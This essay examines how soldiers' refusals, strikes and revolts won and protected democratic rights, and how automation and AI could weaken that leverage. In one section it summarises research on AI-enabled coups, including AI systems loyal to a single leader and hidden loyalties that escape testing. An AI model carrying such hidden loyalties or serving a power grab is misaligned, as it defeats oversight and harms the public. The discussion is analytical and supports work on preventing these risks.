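Ingesson and colleagues found that conscript armies did not protect democracies from coups either. Conscripts helped overthrow Chile's elected government in 1973. In 1961 French conscripts in Algeria refused to follow generals who had rebelled against President de Gaulle, but the researchers regard this as an exception.

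More recent wars have tended to damage democracy. In *War and Democratic Backsliding* (2026), Benmelech and Monteiro examine conflicts since 1948 and find that institutions weaken as soon as fighting starts, keep weakening for almost a decade and do not recover. The damage appears only in some conflicts, including civil wars and wars the government wins. It comes from censorship, purges of judges and suspended constitutions, none of which the governments needed in order to fight. A government at war with part of its population has less reason to reward everyone for serving.

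### Railways, missiles and the end of the mass army

Governments did not always have a use for millions of soldiers. Armies once had to live largely off the land they crossed, and Napoleon's moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways removed this limit by carrying men, food and ammunition together. In their data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, the average wartime force grew from about 95,000 in the seventeenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth. It stayed below 2% of the population until 1900, then doubled to 3.4%.

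The researchers looked for sudden changes at three dates. They found none after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, wartime forces were about 2 million larger on average. After 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical, they were about 1.2 million smaller. Most of the increase after 1859 disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of each country's railway track, which suggests that railways were the main cause. States preparing for war might have built more railways, but the researchers cite evidence that such states mostly took control of existing lines.

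The evidence that missiles shrank armies is weaker, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970 and were acquiring nuclear weapons and many other new arms in the same decades. Still, most European powers made conscription universal only after the railways came, as Austria did in 1868 and Russia in 1874. If Onorato and colleagues are right, ordinary men gained some of their leverage because a new technology made them useful in large numbers, and later technologies took some of it away long before AI.

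Democracy survived this loss. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, the United States stopped drafting men in 1973, France followed around the turn of the century, and Germany in 2011. None of them took the vote away from the men they no longer needed. Other countries extended the vote to people they did not conscript. India introduced universal suffrage in its 1950 constitution although it had no conscription. Switzerland conscripted men throughout the twentieth century and gave women the vote in national elections in 1971, although the army still had no need to conscript them.

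So a right can outlast the need that helped create it. This supports the view that democracy does not depend on rulers continuing to need their people. But it is not a complete test, because all these governments still needed taxpayers and workers and still had human police.

The benefits voters receive may be less secure than their right to vote. Ingesson and colleagues cite Scheve and Stasavage's finding that governments raised taxes on the rich during the world wars to compensate soldiers for their sacrifice. The top rate of US income tax was 94% in 1944, 70% when the draft ended and 37% in 2025. That timing is what we would expect if the rich had paid more partly because the state needed everyone else to fight, although globalization and changing ideas about economics probably account for much of the fall.

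### When troops will not fire

In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had fired on a crowd one day mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within a week. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police defected, either by changing sides or by ignoring orders.

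Chenoweth and Stephan argue that large, peaceful crowds make soldiers more likely to defect. A bigger crowd is more likely to include a soldier's relatives and neighbours, and soldiers find it harder to justify shooting people who are not attacking them.

Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns. The data leave out movements that never reached 1,000 participants, so they miss many that the police crushed early. Alexei Anisin argued that the list also omits some larger campaigns and classes some partly violent ones as nonviolent. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that riots and stone-throwing accompanied many transitions to democracy. These criticisms don't disprove the importance of defections, but soldiers often abandon a ruler because they think he is about to lose, so some defections may be a result of a campaign's success rather than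 its cause. Peaceful campaigns have also become less effective. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 65% in the 1990s.

Egypt and Bahrain had uprisings within weeks of each other in early 2011. In Egypt the police fired on demonstrators but lost control of the streets on 28 January, and President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army. Three days later the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters. Mubarak resigned on 11 February, after more than 800 people had died.

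Most of the army's ordinary soldiers were conscripts, so its generals had good reason to doubt that they would obey an order to kill large numbers of Egyptians. Many of the generals also wanted Mubarak gone because they did not want his son to succeed him. We can't tell which reason mattered more. In 2013 the army removed Egypt's elected president, and weeks later security forces killed at least 800 of his supporters at a protest camp in Cairo, most of them in a single day, even though Egypt still had conscription, including in its riot police. Soldiers won't necessarily use their leverage to protect the public, and generals who can remove a president can also take power themselves.

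In Bahrain a far larger share of the population protested. Perhaps 100,000 people joined the biggest marches, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. Most citizens are Shia Muslims, but the ruling family is Sunni, and the security forces recruited few Shia and many Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. In March Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 troops and the United Arab Emirates about 500 police to support the government. Bahraini forces then cleared the protesters' main camp, and the monarchy survived.

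Foreign recruits had few relatives in the crowd and owed their jobs, and often their right to live in Bahrain, to the government. Bahraini Sunnis in the forces also helped the government survive, and Saudi support mattered a great deal. But Bahrain suggests that police are less likely to refuse orders during a large protest when rulers recruit them from outside the protesting population.

A single refusal may achieve nothing. In May 1989 the Chinese government ordered General Xu Qinxian to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against protesters. He refused, and a military court later sent him to prison. Another commander took his place, and the 38th was among the units that fought their way into the city on the night of 3 June. The government could proceed without Xu because enough other officers obeyed.

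### How automation affects recruitment and refusal

By most estimates, drones now cause the majority of casualties in the war in Ukraine. Each side jams the radio links between the other's drones and their pilots, so both have added software that can steer a drone through the last part of its flight, usually to a target that a person has chosen. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

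Yet the armies still need people. Ukraine lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it was short of soldiers. Russia has offered recruits bonuses worth more than most of them could earn in a year, freed prisoners who agreed to fight, and used thousands of North Korean troops. It has attracted recruits with money and pardons instead of political rights. Machines that could replace infantry would reduce the need for soldiers, but rich democracies have already gone through much of that reduction, and their citizens have kept the vote.

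Losing the people who can refuse orders would be newer and more dangerous. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to replace soldiers, officials and workers might be loyal to a single leader. Such a leader would not need to persuade anyone, and could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

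The authors expect courts, the press and people inside the institutions to push for AI systems that obey the law, so they do not think the systems would be blindly loyal by default. But they worry that a head of state could demand personal loyalty and get it, particularly if a military rival made everyone feel there was no time for safeguards. An army might also instruct its systems to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief without settling which comes first. They also worry that someone could build in a hidden loyalty that testers would miss.

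All of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed when the paper was written, and on governments using it widely in their armies and ministries. No country has yet given AI that role. The paper recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, have independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power. Designers could also build military AI to refuse unlawful orders.

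Human armies are not always loyal to the public, as events in Chile and Egypt showed. Automation could even make it harder for generals to stage a coup. But soldiers may disagree with one another, and anyone planning to use them against the public has to worry about what they will do. A ruler whose machines all follow the same instructions would have much less to worry about.

Surveillance can make refusal less important by stopping a crowd from forming. Such surveillance used to take many people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and well over 150,000 informers, in a country of 16 million. Software can now do part of that work by recognizing faces, tracking phones and reading messages.

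The best evidence of facial recognition's effect on unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments bought more of the technology after protests, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The researchers used the weather to help separate cause from effect. Protests are more common in good weather, but good weather increased them less where the police had bought more of the technology.

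Surveillance did not prevent the protests against China's Covid restrictions in November 2022, although police later traced some participants through their phones. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iranian authorities were using drones and facial recognition to enforce the law requiring women to wear headscarves. They also had a phone app that let approved members of the public report women in cars. So Iran still relied on people to watch one another, but it needed fewer officers on the street to enforce the law.

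A government can use the same tools on its own forces. If it can identify officers who sympathize with protesters, it can move them elsewhere before giving the order.

### Promises to keep a human in command

Governments have made some promises about this, mainly with war in mind. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called the agreement a good place to start.

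China and the US cooperated little further until a summit in May 2026, when they agreed to begin official talks on AI (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

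Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. In an interview afterwards, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first promise would cover a drone choosing whom to attack, while the second could leave that choice to the drone once a person had started the operation.

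Nobody can settle the difference by reading the agreement because, according to a Voice of America report that month, no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

Even a clear, binding promise of this kind would not preserve the power to refuse. Suppose each officer has a 5% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, whatever the others do. The order succeeds 95% of the time if one officer controls all the weapons, but only about 8% of the time if 50 officers must all obey.

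In real armies, a ruler rarely needs every unit, as Beijing showed, and officers watch one another, so one refusal may lead to many or to none. But it is still much harder to find thousands of soldiers who will all obey than to find one officer, because a ruler who needs only one can choose the most loyal person available and replace that person if the choice turns out to be wrong.

That one person may also have little real control. A human role is nominal if law or custom requires a person to fill it but that person cannot in practice change or stop the outcome. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack. The army denied that the system chose targets and said that its analysts had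 to check each one independently. If the officers' account is right, a human took part in every decision but in those cases had almost no time to disagree.

One person with time and authority can still prevent a disaster. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American nuclear missiles was a false alarm. That is a good reason to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but doing so does not spread power very widely. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval, which is consistent with what Biden and Xi agreed.

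The promises between Washington and Beijing also do not cover police. Either government could use autonomous machines against its own citizens without breaking the nuclear pledge, and it could probably satisfy Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement by having one person give the order.

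## Workers: strikes, revolt and the extension of the vote

Most people never carry a weapon for the state, but they can stop working or join a revolt. In nineteenth-century Europe, strikes and revolts often happened together, and many governments responded by extending the right to vote.

### Why a frightened elite might share power

Poor voters are likely to tax the rich, so it is not obvious why rich people who controlled a government would let them vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, offer an explanation based on fear. In their model a rich minority governs a poor majority:

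1. In most years the poor are too disorganized to revolt, and the rich give them nothing.
2. Occasionally a slump or a lost war gives the poor a chance. If they revolt they will win, though the fighting will destroy part of the economy they take over.
3. The rich can offer to share their income, but everyone knows they will stop once the danger has passed.
4. If such chances come often, the poor can expect regular payments and accept the offer. If they are rare, the poor do better to revolt while they can.
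5. The rich can prevent this by extending the franchise. Poor voters then set the taxes every year, including the years when they could not have revolted.

This is the same commitment problem that Ticchi and Vindigni describe for soldiers, with a revolt in place of a refusal to fight.

An invented example shows why it matters how often the threat returns. Suppose that a poor person earns 10 a year and that the highest workable tax on the rich would add 6. A revolt would leave each poor person with 14 a year for good. People value next year's income at 90% of this year's. In the model, an offer to share income during a crisis is then worth the same as a steady yearly income of

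*16 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 6*,

where *q* is the chance that the poor will be able to revolt in any later year. If *q* is 0.1, the offer is worth about 11.1. That is less than 14, so only the vote, worth 16, will prevent a revolt. If *q* is 0.7, the offer is worth about 14.4 and the poor accept it. The rich can keep political power as long as *q* is above about 0.63.

A well-organized working class may win generous benefits without gaining political power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and an early welfare state but no democratic government until the end of the First World War. British workers were less organized, yet Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute much the same contrast to the danger of war, and two or three countries are too few to decide between the two explanations.

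The model implies that people who expect AI to make future threats rarer should refuse payments and insist on a permanent say while they can still get one. But like Ticchi and Vindigni's, it assumes that the rich cannot take the vote back. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the following year.

The chance to revolt may also pass quickly. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) models people who rebel only after a sharp fall in living standards and who gradually get used to the decline. With plausible figures for how fast they adjust, the opportunity lasts roughly four to nine years. If that is right, the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might never provoke a revolt.

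### When force is cheaper than reform

The original model leaves out the option of shooting the protesters. Acemoglu and Robinson added it in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005), where the rich compare what repression would destroy with what democracy would take. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, give a simple version of the condition. The elite prefers reform to repression if

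*cost of repression > yearly loss under democracy ÷ (1 − β)*,

where *β* is the value people place on next year's income relative to this year's. With *β* at 0.9, as in the earlier example, the long-run cost of democracy is ten times the yearly loss.

An elite that uses repression to avoid the cost of democracy faces two other costs. It pays for police and damaged property, and it loses output because people in prison or on strike are not working. The models do not separate these two costs, but AI could reduce either one without the other.

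| Situation | Police and damage | Lost output | Total cost of repression | Long-run cost of democracy | Elite's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 150 | 240 | 200 | Reform |
| Force becomes cheaper | 30 | 150 | 180 | 200 | Repression |
| Workers become less necessary | 90 | 30 | 120 | 200 | Repression |
| The same, but democracy would tax the rich less | 90 | 30 | 120 | 100 | Reform |

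In the third row, repression has become attractive only because the elite loses less when people stop working, not because its weapons have improved. The example assumes that one crackdown ends the danger. An elite that expected to need several would have more reason to reform.

Many elites have made the bargain in the last row, accepting elections along with an upper house or a constitution that protects their property. The bargain works only up to a point, because people who expect little from voting may still revolt.

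Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracy is most likely to emerge at middling levels of inequality. In a very equal society, for which they suggest Singapore as an example, few people want to revolt. In a very unequal one, such as apartheid South Africa, they suggest the rich have so much to lose that they fight. If AI sent most income to the owners of machines, it could push an autocracy towards the level of inequality at which the rich fight. But AI could also make revolt more tempting. Rebels who seize a conventional factory need its engineers, who may have fled, while a largely automated plant might keep running for whoever held it.

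Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Democratization or Repression?* that the poor may take small concessions as a sign of weakness and demand more, which leaves the elite to choose between force and full democracy. Britain does not fit this argument very well, since it took almost a century to move from the first Reform Act to equal voting rights for women.

### Did the threat of revolt win the vote?

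Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the British reform bill of 1831, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." He may have believed this, but saying it was also a good way to persuade nervous landowners. Better evidence has to come from comparing places where the threat of revolt was larger with places where it was smaller.

Aidt and Jensen tested whether the threat of revolution led rulers to extend the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938. A country's own riots are a poor measure of that threat, because reform can cause unrest as well as follow it, so they used revolutions in other countries, from which both rulers and would-be rebels could see what might happen at home. In March 1848, for example, Denmark's king could follow the news as revolution spread day by day across central Europe, and he gave way to the crowd outside his palace.

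In 12 western European countries, each additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. In a wider sample of 21 countries, it was associated with 75% higher odds of a reform that year, which would raise a 4% chance of reform to about 7%. The effect was stronger when the revolution was nearby, and weaker in more unequal countries, where elites had more to lose.

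A revolution in Paris and a reform in Copenhagen might both come from the spread of liberal ideas. Aidt and Jensen tried to account for this by recording where some 370 liberal writers lived, but this did not change the result. They also removed everything that affected all the countries in a given year, so that only distance from the revolution mattered. The effect of revolution on reform remained, but was less certain. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports a similar link between threats and reform in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007.

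England shows in more detail how fear changed votes. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began to burn haystacks and smash threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. The unrest spread across southern England, and landowners received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", an invented name. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots around the 244 English constituencies. Most of the riots fell between two general elections, the second of which, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on reform.

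Each additional riot within 10 kilometres of a constituency raised the share of its seats won by the reforming Whigs and their Radical allies by about 0.47 percentage points. On this estimate, the riots lifted the average share from 42.9% to 48.1%. The actual share in 1831 was 56.6%, so the riots account for more than a third of the rise. Other methods produced larger estimates, including one that used each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks to help predict how many riots it had, because the riots spread along the roads from there. Riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, held before most of them happened, which suggests that they had not simply broken out in places that already favoured the Whigs.

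The labourers' revolt against machines frightened one part of the propertied classes into sharing power with another, but the labourers themselves got nothing from the Reform Act. It raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters owned or rented property. The courts had 19 rioters hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia.

The reform bill passed its first important vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. In a later paper, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck examined how MPs decided. They found that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were important, and that some MPs expected their counties to gain seats. Urban violence had some influence, but they found no effect from rural violence. The Swing riots seem to have influenced voters more than sitting MPs.

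Others argue that politicians extended the vote to win elections. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the Reform Act of 1867 although they had opposed a milder Liberal bill the year before. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the act was poorly suited to winning votes for his party. It raised the number of voters by 145% in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where they were strong. The Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson do accept that changing values mattered more than fear of revolt in giving women the vote.

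Workers seem to have benefited from getting the vote. The share of English ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, though the First World War came in between. The wider evidence is more mixed. Aidt's *Democratization and the Size of Government* finds that governments in western Europe spent more per person as the franchise widened before 1913, but that the effect on revenue varied a great deal between countries.

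### Why factory workers had more success than peasants

Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, recorded which social groups took part in mass movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006, and which groups dominated each movement. Democracy was more likely to follow when industrial workers or the urban middle classes dominated the movement, though this result was more consistent for industrial workers.

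They argue that these groups had both a reason to want democracy and the means to fight for it. Peasants often outnumbered them but lived far apart and far from the capital. Factory workers saw one another every day, had unions, and could do expensive damage by striking. Such workers are also more common in rich, urban countries, which may become democratic for other reasons, so the comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of the protests.

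In Belgium, a strike won the vote almost directly. In April 1893 parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and the workers' party called a general strike, which coal miners joined in large numbers. Within a week, after troops had killed several demonstrators, parliament gave every man the vote, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes. The electorate grew tenfold. Workers struck again in 1902 to end the extra votes, but the government did not give in.

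Manufacturing workers have the best record, but their share of the American workforce has fallen from about 30% in the early 1950s to about 8% now. Office workers and programmers can organize too, but AI threatens to replace them at least as quickly.

### Coal, oil and the power to stop an economy

Miners were more prominent in these struggles than their numbers alone would explain. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that their power came from their place in the energy supply. By 1900 industrial countries ran on coal, which came from a few coalfields along a few railway lines. Miners worked underground in small groups with little supervision. If miners, railwaymen and dockers stopped work together, factories and trains ran out of fuel within weeks. American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average industrial worker between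 1881 and 1905. Mitchell thinks this ability to cut off energy helped workers across Europe win the vote and, later, the welfare state.

Oil needed fewer workers than coal, and they worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pumps and pipelines did much of the work that miners and railwaymen had done for coal. A tanker could also change course if one port was on strike. According to Mitchell, American planners encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after 1945 partly to weaken the coal unions.

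Britain's miners lost bargaining power when the country became able to manage without them for longer. In 1972 they picketed power stations and coal depots until the government cut off electricity to homes and factories, and they won a large pay rise. Another dispute two years later put much of British industry on a three-day week. Edward Heath, the prime minister, called an election over who governed the country and lost office. When the miners struck again in 1984, they were as skilled as they had been in 1972, but Margaret Thatcher's government had built up huge stocks of coal, and power stations burned far more oil. Many miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working. The strike collapsed after a year.

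Critics think Mitchell overstates the role of fuel. Finland had hardly any coal when it gave all men and women the vote in 1906, after a general strike. The Ruhr had some of Europe's largest coalfields, yet its miners lived under an emperor until 1918. Oil workers have also stopped economies, as Iran's did in 1978, and Western Europe's welfare states grew fastest while oil was replacing coal. Andreas Malm even argues, in *Fossil Capital* (2016), that coal at first strengthened employers. In his account, British mill owners gave up cheap water power for steam because steam let them move to towns where workers were plentiful and easy to replace.

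These objections count against the idea that coal produced democracy, a stronger claim than Mitchell needs. They are weaker against his point that a small group can have enormous leverage if it controls something everyone else uses and can't quickly get elsewhere.

### Recent strikes over automation

Dockworkers still have that kind of leverage. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them went on strike and closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a pay rise of roughly 62% over six years. The contract they approved in February 2025, which lasts until 2030, also rules out full automation and requires ports that introduce semi-automated cranes to hire people to work alongside them.

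Hollywood's writers took much longer to win their dispute. About 11,500 of them struck for 148 days in 2023. Studios agreed not to credit AI as a writer or force writers to use it, but did not agree to stop training AI on scripts. Actors, who struck for 118 days the same year, won the right to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital copy of them. Studios can still create a wholly artificial performer, but must tell the union and negotiate first.

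These agreements show that workers can limit automation while employers still need them. In 2023 a studio could not have made a good series with AI alone, so it lost little by promising not to try. The promise became more valuable as the technology improved, but the writers' contract ran for only three years and came up for renewal in 2026, when studios had much better AI. The poor majority in Acemoglu and Robinson's account has the same difficulty, since a concession that must be won again every few years lasts only as long as the threat behind it. The contracts also protected the terms of work but did not guarantee jobs, and in 2025 film and television employment in Los Angeles was still far below its 2022 level.

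### What has happened to workers' bargaining power so far

Labour's share of American national income was falling long before AI could write a script. Autor and Kausik report a drop from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. A narrower Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, its lowest since records began in 1947. The levels of the two series are not comparable.

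Workers' share of a company's output can fall without weakening their position. Suppose a company produces 100 a day and pays 60 of it to workers. A one-day strike costs the workers 60 and the owners 40. If the workers' share falls to 40 and the company still cannot run without them, the same strike costs them 40 and the owners 60. This is why strikes at highly automated ports are so damaging. The workers' position collapses only when the company can keep operating during a strike.

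Evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed and already dated. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while employment of older workers had held steady. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using Danish records from 2023 and 2024, found almost no effect on pay or hours. If the American pattern continues, employers will be able to cut their workforces without dismissing anybody, which gives unions little to strike over because the people who lose out were never hired.

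There is less evidence on bargaining itself. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 people of working age in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Jacobs asked them how large a guaranteed income, as a share of their salary, would persuade them to give up their job. Those who thought AI more likely to automate their work would settle for less, by 2 to 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat. This suggests that fear of AI could make workers cheaper to buy out before AI replaces any of them. But Jacobs points out that pessimistic people might both expect to lose their jobs and accept less money, and nobody in the survey was negotiating with an employer.

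The same survey casts some doubt on whether money would be enough to prevent unrest. One worker in five would refuse to leave their job even for 120% of their salary. Among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, the belief that politics is "rigged" rose most steeply in those who valued work for its purpose, company or status. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor want only income, so a large enough payment always calms them, but people who also want to be useful may be harder to satisfy.

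### Which workers could hold out longest

The workers with the most lasting leverage will probably be those whose absence quickly causes damage and whom nobody can replace before it becomes unbearable. Electricians who repair power lines are good candidates, because they work in unpredictable places where robots still struggle. So are technicians who keep data centres and chip factories running. Teachers and nurses may keep their jobs for a long time because people want a human in those roles, but a government can let a school stay closed for weeks more easily than it can leave a city without power.

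Air traffic controllers have shown that the timing of a work stoppage can matter more than the number of workers involved. When about 13,000 of them struck in 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000. The government was ready for the strike and used supervisors and military controllers to keep most flights going, and the union was destroyed. In January 2019, during a federal budget dispute that had left 800,000 government employees without pay for 35 days, about ten controllers stayed home sick. Flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped, and President Trump agreed to reopen the government the same day, though other pressures had also been building.

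Researchers at AI companies also have leverage for now. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The researchers' leverage depends on AI remaining worse than they are at AI research, and their employers are trying to automate that research.

The last workers still needed would be well paid. If machines did nineteen of the twenty steps in making a product, whoever did the remaining step could halt production by refusing to work. But the more that person charged, the more an employer would gain by automating the step, so high wages would attract engineers to work on it.

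Such workers also might not bargain for anyone else. In 1960 dockworkers on the American west coast accepted new machinery in return for $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and a guaranteed income. The union's job was to represent its members, and only fully registered members qualified. Casual workers got almost nothing, and the men who would have worked on the docks a generation later had no part in the talks.

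Sometimes workers in a strong position do hold out for others. In August 1980 the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk offered its strikers a pay rise and gave dismissed colleagues their jobs back. Their leader, Lech Wałęsa, declared the strike over. Workers from smaller enterprises protested that the government would crush them if the shipyard gave up, and enough shipbuilders stayed to keep the strike going. Two weeks later the government agreed to allow independent trade unions. It banned them again under martial law, but after more strikes in 1988 it negotiated the partly free elections that ended communist rule.

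The Gdańsk workers wanted the right to form unions, which, unlike a pay rise, would be hard to limit to one shipyard and is much safer if everybody has it. They also lived among the people they were helping and expected to need their support in the next dispute. A few hundred well-paid technicians at a data centre might have neither of these reasons to help other people.

Workers' power also depends on whether the law lets them strike in support of other workers. When mechanics at Tesla's Swedish workshops struck for a collective agreement in October 2023, dockworkers refused to unload the company's cars, electricians stopped servicing its chargers, and postal workers stopped delivering its number plates. Swedish law allows such sympathy strikes. The United States has banned most of them since 1947 and Britain since 1990, so even indispensable workers there can legally strike for little beyond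 their own pay and conditions. Even in Sweden, Tesla brought in replacements and had still not signed an agreement after two years.

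## Elections: why rulers accept results, and whether votes hold without other leverage

Workers and soldiers helped to win the vote, but it matters little unless rulers who lose elections leave office, and they often still command an army when they lose. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, cites the philosopher Karl Popper's view that democracy is the only system in which citizens can get rid of a government without bloodshed. That requires rulers to leave peacefully, and no higher authority can make a national government do so. Democracy therefore has to be self-enforcing, like the constitutions that North and Weingast describe. Those in power must do better by holding elections and accepting the results than by refusing. Political scientists have offered three main explanations of how this can happen, and each relies to a different degree on ordinary people's ability to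 hurt a ruler who refuses.

### Votes as a measure of force

In 1908 the German sociologist Georg Simmel suggested that a vote lets people find out who would win a fight without having one. If everyone is about equally strong, the larger side would probably win a fight, so the smaller side may as well give in once it has seen the count.

The idea that votes hold because they show which side would win a fight assumes that numbers decide fights, which was more plausible when armies consisted of millions of riflemen. Myanmar's main civilian party won 396 of the 476 seats contested in November 2020, and the army seized power three months later. Armed resistance then drove the army out of much of the country, so numbers still mattered. But British governments leave office when they lose elections, even though those elections don't show who could defeat the country's roughly 70,000 regular soldiers.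 If votes held only because they stood for force, democracy should have become much weaker as armies became small and professional. Autonomous weapons would remove most of the remaining link between a side's numbers and its strength.

Force can also affect how people vote. Bas and Stone, in *Probabilistic Democracy*, find that voters often re-elect leaders because they fear the conflict that might follow a defeat. In Liberia's 1997 election the warlord Charles Taylor won about 75% of the vote, partly because many people expected him to go back to war if he lost.

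### Losing now to win later

A party may also accept defeat because it expects to win another time. Przeworski made this argument in 1991, and Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a draft of the article he published in 2011, turns it into a formula. Two parties can hold elections, or either can try to seize power for good. Let *p* be a party's chance of winning an election, *q* its chance of winning a fight, and *α* the share of the prize that a fight would destroy. The party prefers elections when

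*p ≥ (1 − α) × q*.

Both parties have to prefer elections for democracy to last. With invented numbers for one of them, party A:

| Share destroyed by a fight | A's chance of winning a fight | A's chance of winning elections must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 35% and 65% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% and 55% |
| 30% | 90% | 63% and 93% |

The acceptable range is exactly as wide as the share that a fight would destroy, so elections are safest when fighting would be ruinous. A takeover by loyal machines that left the factories and data centres running might destroy very little. The parties would then accept elections only if each party's chance of winning an election was almost as high as its chance of winning a fight. In the last row, a well-armed party that won half of all elections would still do better to fight. A party that has just lost also has to wait for its next chance to govern,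 so its electoral prospects need to be somewhat better than the formula gives.

A losing party's prospects of winning later depend on trust. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* (2023) applies the argument to the United States. If one party tries to overturn a result, the other may conclude that it will never win again once that party returns to power. It then becomes less willing to follow the rules, which gives the first party more reason to distrust it.

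Ordinary people have almost no part in this explanation. It requires rivals who can hurt each other, who could be two factions of a small elite, each with its own machines. Such factions might go on taking turns, but the explanation includes no reason for them to let everyone else vote. Fearon similarly argues that rivals who only wanted to take turns could toss a coin, and that if they could divide the benefits of power, they would do better to agree on a split and leave one side in charge.

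### Knowing when to resist

Fearon's explanation builds on a 1997 model by the political scientist Barry Weingast, in which a ruler faces two groups of citizens. The ruler can survive resistance from one group but not from both, so he can rob one as long as the other doesn't resist. A constitution protects both groups if they treat an attack on either as a signal to resist together.

Fearon applies this to a large population in which nobody can see everything the ruler does. If it takes 100,000 protesters to bring down a ruler and he steals half the health budget, a woman might find that her clinic has no medicine. She doesn't know whether the ruler or the clinic's manager took the money, or how many other people are angry, and protesting alone would be dangerous. Everyone else is in the same position, so they all stay at home. In Fearon's model, if people see only what they receive themselves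 and small protests go unnoticed, the only stable outcome is that the ruler takes everything.

Elections help people act together against a ruler in two ways. The result shows how many others are dissatisfied, and because everyone knows the date, people who see the ruler cancel the election or blatantly rig it know at once that others have seen it too. Instead of revolting after every bad year, which would do harm and sometimes be unfair to a ruler who had merely been unlucky, people only need to be ready to revolt if a ruler loses and refuses to leave.

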